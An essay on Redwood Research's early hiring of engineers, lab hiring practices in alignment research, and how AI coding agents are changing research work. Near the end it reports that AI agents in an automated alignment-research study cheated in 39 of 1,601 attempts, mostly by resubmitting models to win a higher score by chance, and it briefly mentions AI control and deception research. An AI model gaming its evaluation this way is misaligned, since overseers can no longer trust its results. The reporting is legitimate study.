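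Steinhardt disagreed with this part. He said that almost any ambitious project looks doomed in hindsight, and that people had advised him against many of his most successful ones. He thought Redwood had picked an interesting problem but had been too slow to see that its methods were failing. Omega replied that their criticism was about entering a well-studied field without a new idea, not about the choice of problem. They thought Redwood might have found such an idea by reading more or talking to specialists. Thomas said that Redwood had reviewed the literature and consulted experts at the start. Omega and Thomas could both be right, since a team can read the main papers and still not recognise a known problem when it appears in its own code.

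They also argued about what counts as experience. The critics had treated Ziegler's four years at OpenAI as equivalent to a new PhD, which they called the usual minimum for a research scientist at a major laboratory. Yafah Edelman, a forum user, objected that modern machine learning is very young and many research scientists did not start with a PhD in it. Omega answered that many jobs at DeepMind and Google Brain did expect one, but conceded that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic had doctorates in other subjects, such as physics, and that a decent number at OpenAI had none. That concession weakens the critique a good deal, since Thomas, for example, has a physics PhD and would have fitted in at either company.

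The critics credited Shlegeris with only three years of software engineering. When someone pointed out that his online profile showed more than ten, Omega explained that they had counted only substantial jobs. Steinhardt rated Shlegeris a stronger researcher than most people with machine learning PhDs. He thought Shlegeris was weaker than them at experiments but very strong on concepts, and would do best working with a good experimentalist. This led some of the critics to raise their opinion of Shlegeris. Steinhardt was not a neutral judge, because he had advised Redwood, but he had also seen the work firsthand.

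Omega estimated that a senior researcher would have cost $200,000 to $300,000 a year, and that Redwood had spent as much as 25 to 30 per cent of its money on expanding projects before it had a research agenda it was confident in. If so, a few senior hires would have been cheap by comparison. But another forum user noted that senior researchers were among the people the field most lacked, as Shlegeris had said in 2021.

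### What the leaders think went wrong

Redwood talked seriously with Ethan Perez and Rohin Shah and came close to hiring both, but Perez went to Anthropic and Shah stayed at Google DeepMind. Shlegeris thinks that either would have made a larger staff work "wildly better", and that Perez would have pushed for quick, small projects. Greenblatt was less sure, because Perez did not know in 2022 what he knows now and, to make much difference, would have had to insist on the right opinions and not on others he held at the time.

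Shlegeris's main lesson was that an organisation should work out what it wants to do and what it is good at before hiring many people. Greenblatt attributed their poor judgement in interpretability to not being very good researchers yet. Among other things, they were bad at getting a rough first version working.

Redwood's later projects suggest that team size mattered as well. Its main 2023 paper took about four months, with two or three people working on it on average. The follow-up took 16 or 17 months. People came and went, and for part of that time only Aryan Bhatt worked on it full-time. Greenblatt concluded that a few people who take full responsibility for a project finish it sooner. However, the first project also had a convenient experimental set-up, which Shlegeris attributed partly to luck, and many of the people on the second were less experienced. Several of them have since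 become productive researchers at Redwood.

### Testing the case for engineers

There is fairly good evidence that strong programmers can do empirical alignment research. Redwood's staff built working tools, ran large experiments and published papers at leading conferences, and other safety organisations wanted to hire people from its programmes. It is less clear how much of this work was done by programmers without PhDs, because Redwood never published a list of its employees' qualifications and some early staff had research backgrounds.

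Redwood's early record on research direction is poor, but the lack of doctorates doesn't fully explain it. Christiano, one of the most respected researchers in the field, had proposed the classifier project and thought the move into interpretability was reasonable. Day-to-day decisions, especially about how to design an experiment and when to stop, seem to have done more harm than the choice of projects. People can learn to make these decisions well in a PhD, but Greenblatt's career suggests they can also learn on the job if their employer can tolerate a few failed projects.

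Redwood's attempt to grow quickly by hiring engineers did not work. In 2022 it had about 20 people under leaders who were still learning to choose projects, and hiring more good programmers would have made that problem worse.

We can't tell from this what a team of PhDs would have done with the same money. They might have read the literature more carefully and given up sooner, or chosen safer projects and learned less. The critics thought Redwood's paper on indirect object identification was no more impressive than two cheaper projects from elsewhere. Two PhD students did one of those projects, but two independent researchers did most of the other, so the comparison is better evidence for small teams than for PhDs.

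## Is alignment research still short of engineers?

In November 2021, while Redwood was recruiting for its first bootcamp, Andy Jones wrote in *AI safety needs great engineers* that a shortage of great engineers was limiting safety work at Anthropic. Several other safety organisations had told him the same. He attributed the shortage to GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI had released the year before. Until then, people worried about AI had mostly been limited to predicting what might go wrong. Now they could run experiments on a real system, but the experiments required custom software of hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines, and few people in the field had learned to work on software that large.

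Jones suggested that readers ask themselves whether, with a few weeks' work, they could add a feature to a major machine learning library or fix a serious bug in one. He liked this test because it was very close to what he and his colleagues did all day. Every engineer at Anthropic had been a great software engineer before coming to AI safety. Experience with distributed systems or with reading machine learning papers was welcome but optional, and Jones did not mention degrees.

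Jones went further than Redwood's leaders had in the AMA, because he thought the boundary between engineering and research was disappearing. Anthropic did not sharply distinguish the two. The GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers, and one of Anthropic's purest researchers had spent a week rewriting a communication protocol. Jones thought many engineers still imagined a laboratory where researchers write prototypes and engineers tidy them up. They therefore applied for research jobs, and did worse because interviewers judged them on skills they were weaker in.

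Many working programmers could not pass Jones's test. One commenter, a self-taught web developer, had spent four frustrating years looking for a way into AI safety. To the commenter, the message seemed to be that AI was an emergency but that only a "99th percentile programmer" who could live in the Bay Area could help. The commenter was also surprised that Redwood had not expected the 500 applications its bootcamp received. Someone with more than five years of ordinary experience asked how to become the kind of engineer Jones wanted. Jones had meant to publish advice on this too, but had found the subject much harder than he expected. Others could not move to work from an office, which Anthropic required.

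In 2021, the laboratories were therefore short of people who could already work on large machine learning systems and would live nearby, not of willing programmers.

### PhDs at other laboratories

Labs also differed in what they let people without PhDs do. In April 2022, someone on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether any safety lab would hire self-taught machine learning engineers. The first person to reply named Redwood, Anthropic and OpenAI's safety team, and said DeepMind had a reputation for caring more about credentials. Shlegeris understood that DeepMind did not hire people without PhDs as research scientists, and that it restricted its research engineers more than other places did.

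Rohin Shah, who worked on safety at DeepMind, said the first point was basically true, although the formal requirement was a PhD in a technical field or equivalent practical experience. He disagreed with the second because he could name two research engineers leading safety projects. He thought people with PhDs led projects more often because they were usually better at it, and he expected the same pattern at OpenAI and Anthropic. Beth Barnes, who had worked at DeepMind, knew research engineers there who had found it hard to lead projects because of their job title. She also knew of people OpenAI or Anthropic had hired without even an undergraduate degree. She had bad experiences at DeepMind that seemed connected to not having a PhD, though she said a lack of research ability could also explain them. Nobody in the exchange had figures, and Shah and Barnes may have known different people.

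Shah now leads Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, described a single job, "member of technical staff", in which some people lean towards engineering and others towards science. Applicants do not necessarily need research experience, because some posts depend more on engineering, but the researchers have to be fairly skilled engineers. METR advertises its engineer, scientist and research lead posts together in *Member of Technical Staff, Research*. Anthropic also combines the titles in *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, asking for a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience and offering $350,000 to $500,000 a year. For *Research Engineer, Preparedness*, OpenAI asks for technical experience relevant to AI risk but does not require a degree.

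The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, is an exception. Its job listing, *Research Engineer*, asks for current PhD students or researchers who have co-authored at least one paper at a top conference, though it says the center may overlook the degree for exceptional candidates with many publications. By contrast, Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models in London, was recruiting backend and full-stack engineers in January 2026, and the frustrated web developer of 2021 could have applied. Apollo credited its internal tools with dramatically speeding up its research.

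Redwood's own advertisements are closer to Apollo's than to the Center for AI Safety's. Redwood Research's *Member of Technical Staff* describes software engineering that includes running many AI agents in parallel and running moderately large experiments efficiently. A copy of the advertisement on a job board lists three or more years' experience but doesn't mention a degree or publications. 80,000 Hours' *Redwood Research* listed five openings in November 2026, none with "engineer" in its title. The empirical researcher post was open to several levels of experience and paid $350,000 to $850,000. A post for a researcher on models' conceptual reasoning paid the same but required at least five years' experience. Redwood does employ people with doctorates. One has a computer science PhD and works on how models reason about questions whose answers nobody can verify, according to MATS's *Caspar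 Oesterheld*.

### What hiring teams want

Job advertisements list the minimum qualifications for applying, and the people hired may far exceed them. Interviews with hiring teams are better evidence of what employers are short of. MATS, a fellowship that places new safety researchers with mentors, has published two rounds of such interviews. In early 2024, yams, Carson Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders.

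They sorted researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to decide what to try next. Connectors have original ideas that join theory to experiments, and Amplifiers manage people and projects. Shlegeris was one of their examples of a Connector. Their main example of an Iterator was Ethan Perez, whom Redwood had tried and failed to hire.

Most organisations wanted Iterators, people who could both build an experiment and make sensible decisions about the next one. Safety teams at the large AI companies had a long backlog of experiments and set a very high bar for software skill, because weaker programmers could get lost in the companies' large codebases. Small organisations ranked Iterators above machine learning engineers, so Iterators were the most wanted even in 2024. Few organisations wanted more Connectors, and one interviewee complained of the many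 "idea guys" already around "who don't actually have very good ideas". Iterators had often been very productive engineers in industry or academia, but those from outside the field could need six months or more of extra training.

MATS interviewed another 23 people in late 2025 and found that the main shortage was of senior researchers who could supervise others. Because organisations had so little time for supervision, they mostly hired people who needed hardly any. They trusted a recommendation from a colleague who had worked with the candidate more than credentials, interviews or publications. They still preferred Iterators, but a majority of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experiments. They also expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years. These are impressions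 from a small number of interviews, and MATS did not formally check how well its 2024 findings had held up.

Redwood asks for a similar mixture when it recruits MATS fellows. According to MATS's *Redwood Research*, the organization wants "fast empirical iterators and strategists" for research on AI control, which means keeping AI systems safe even if they try to get around safeguards. Fellows should be fast at machine learning experiments, thoughtful and articulate about AI safety, and strong at quantitative reasoning. It does not ask for a degree or publications here either. Redwood assigns projects by default, though fellows can suggest their own, so it does not expect every newcomer to arrive with a research direction.

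### When AI writes the code

Jones's argument relied on experiments needing a lot of code that only good engineers could write. At Anthropic, the AI model Claude now writes nearly all the code. Before February 2025, Claude's share of the code entering Anthropic's main codebase was in the low single digits. It had passed 80 per cent by May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). In October, Anthropic disclosed in its stock market filing that the share for September was over 90 per cent, as LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported.

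Research has not sped up as much as coding. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but the median estimate among 130 research staff polled by Anthropic was roughly four times as much output. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026) called the real productivity gain unclear.

One interpretation is that judgement becomes the scarce skill when code is faster to write. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, six of coding and four of deciding what to run and interpreting the results. If coding becomes ten times faster, the project takes 4.6 weeks, and judgement takes up almost nine tenths of that. A lead who had enough good questions for five engineers would then have enough for about two. An organisation like Redwood in 2022 would run out of good work even sooner.

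This example assumes that AI speeds up only the coding. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether models can also choose experiments. They set eight machine learning problems, such as selecting training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. The person or model taking the test described each experiment in words, and a separate AI coder, the same one every time, wrote the code, ran it and reported back. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Programming skill therefore gave little direct advantage, because the AI coder wrote all the experiment code.

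Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time each participant needed to reach a given score, so a model that needs 20 hours where an expert needs 40 is twice as efficient. They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for the experts'. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Shlegeris had stressed trying many ideas quickly, but models are now apparently quite good at choosing which ones to try first.

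The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest human participants began by measuring how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by half or more, though four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. Alignment researchers often have to work without a clear score. They also have to choose the problem, which *TasteVal* did not test.

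In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do alignment research from start to finish. They chose ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), and assigned five Claude agents to each. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes, saw the score and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

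Chen and colleagues scored each test by what share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed, then combined the scores with a geometric mean. A method that closes 40 per cent of the gap on one test and 10 per cent on another gets √(0.4 × 0.1), or 20 per cent, and a method that achieves nothing on one test gets zero overall. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For every failure, the leading method also worked on a test that the agents had never seen.

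For seven of the failures, the agents were compared with 28 safety researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience and each spent up to eight hours on an idea for one failure. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues also ran a comparison that is more informative about research direction. They started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. On problems like these, having an experienced researcher suggest where to start no longer seems to help much.

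People still had to choose the failures, build the tests and guard against cheating. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

Such agents could probably have reduced the failure rate of Redwood's injury classifier quickly, since that rate was easy to measure. But they could not have learned from it that the task was badly chosen.

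Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested something closer to that kind of judgement by showing models pairs of AI-written proposals for safety research and asking which was better. The answers came from experienced researchers, who scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs where the researchers were confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimated that other researchers would agree with these answers 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time. The margin of error was about ten percentage points, so most of the models could have been guessing.

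The human answers may be wrong. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have worked. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither they nor the models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion. So even if the gap between people and models is real, it may not show that people are good at judging proposals.

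Models are thus taking over most of the programming and some of the work of directing research. They can already choose experiments well when someone has defined the problem and the measure of success. People still seem better at deciding which problems matter and whether a measure is good, but there is less evidence for this, and models are improving quickly.

Employers still want engineers for now, but no longer mainly to write code by hand. Farquhar and Shah let candidates use coding agents in every engineering interview and expect most of those who don't to fail. Hiring teams told MATS that senior engineers get much more out of these tools because they notice when the AI has designed something badly, while junior engineers often accept the design and produce code that someone has to rewrite. Ryan Greenblatt learned to direct research on the job at Redwood. If agents run more of the experiments,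 fewer jobs may let programmers learn that way.
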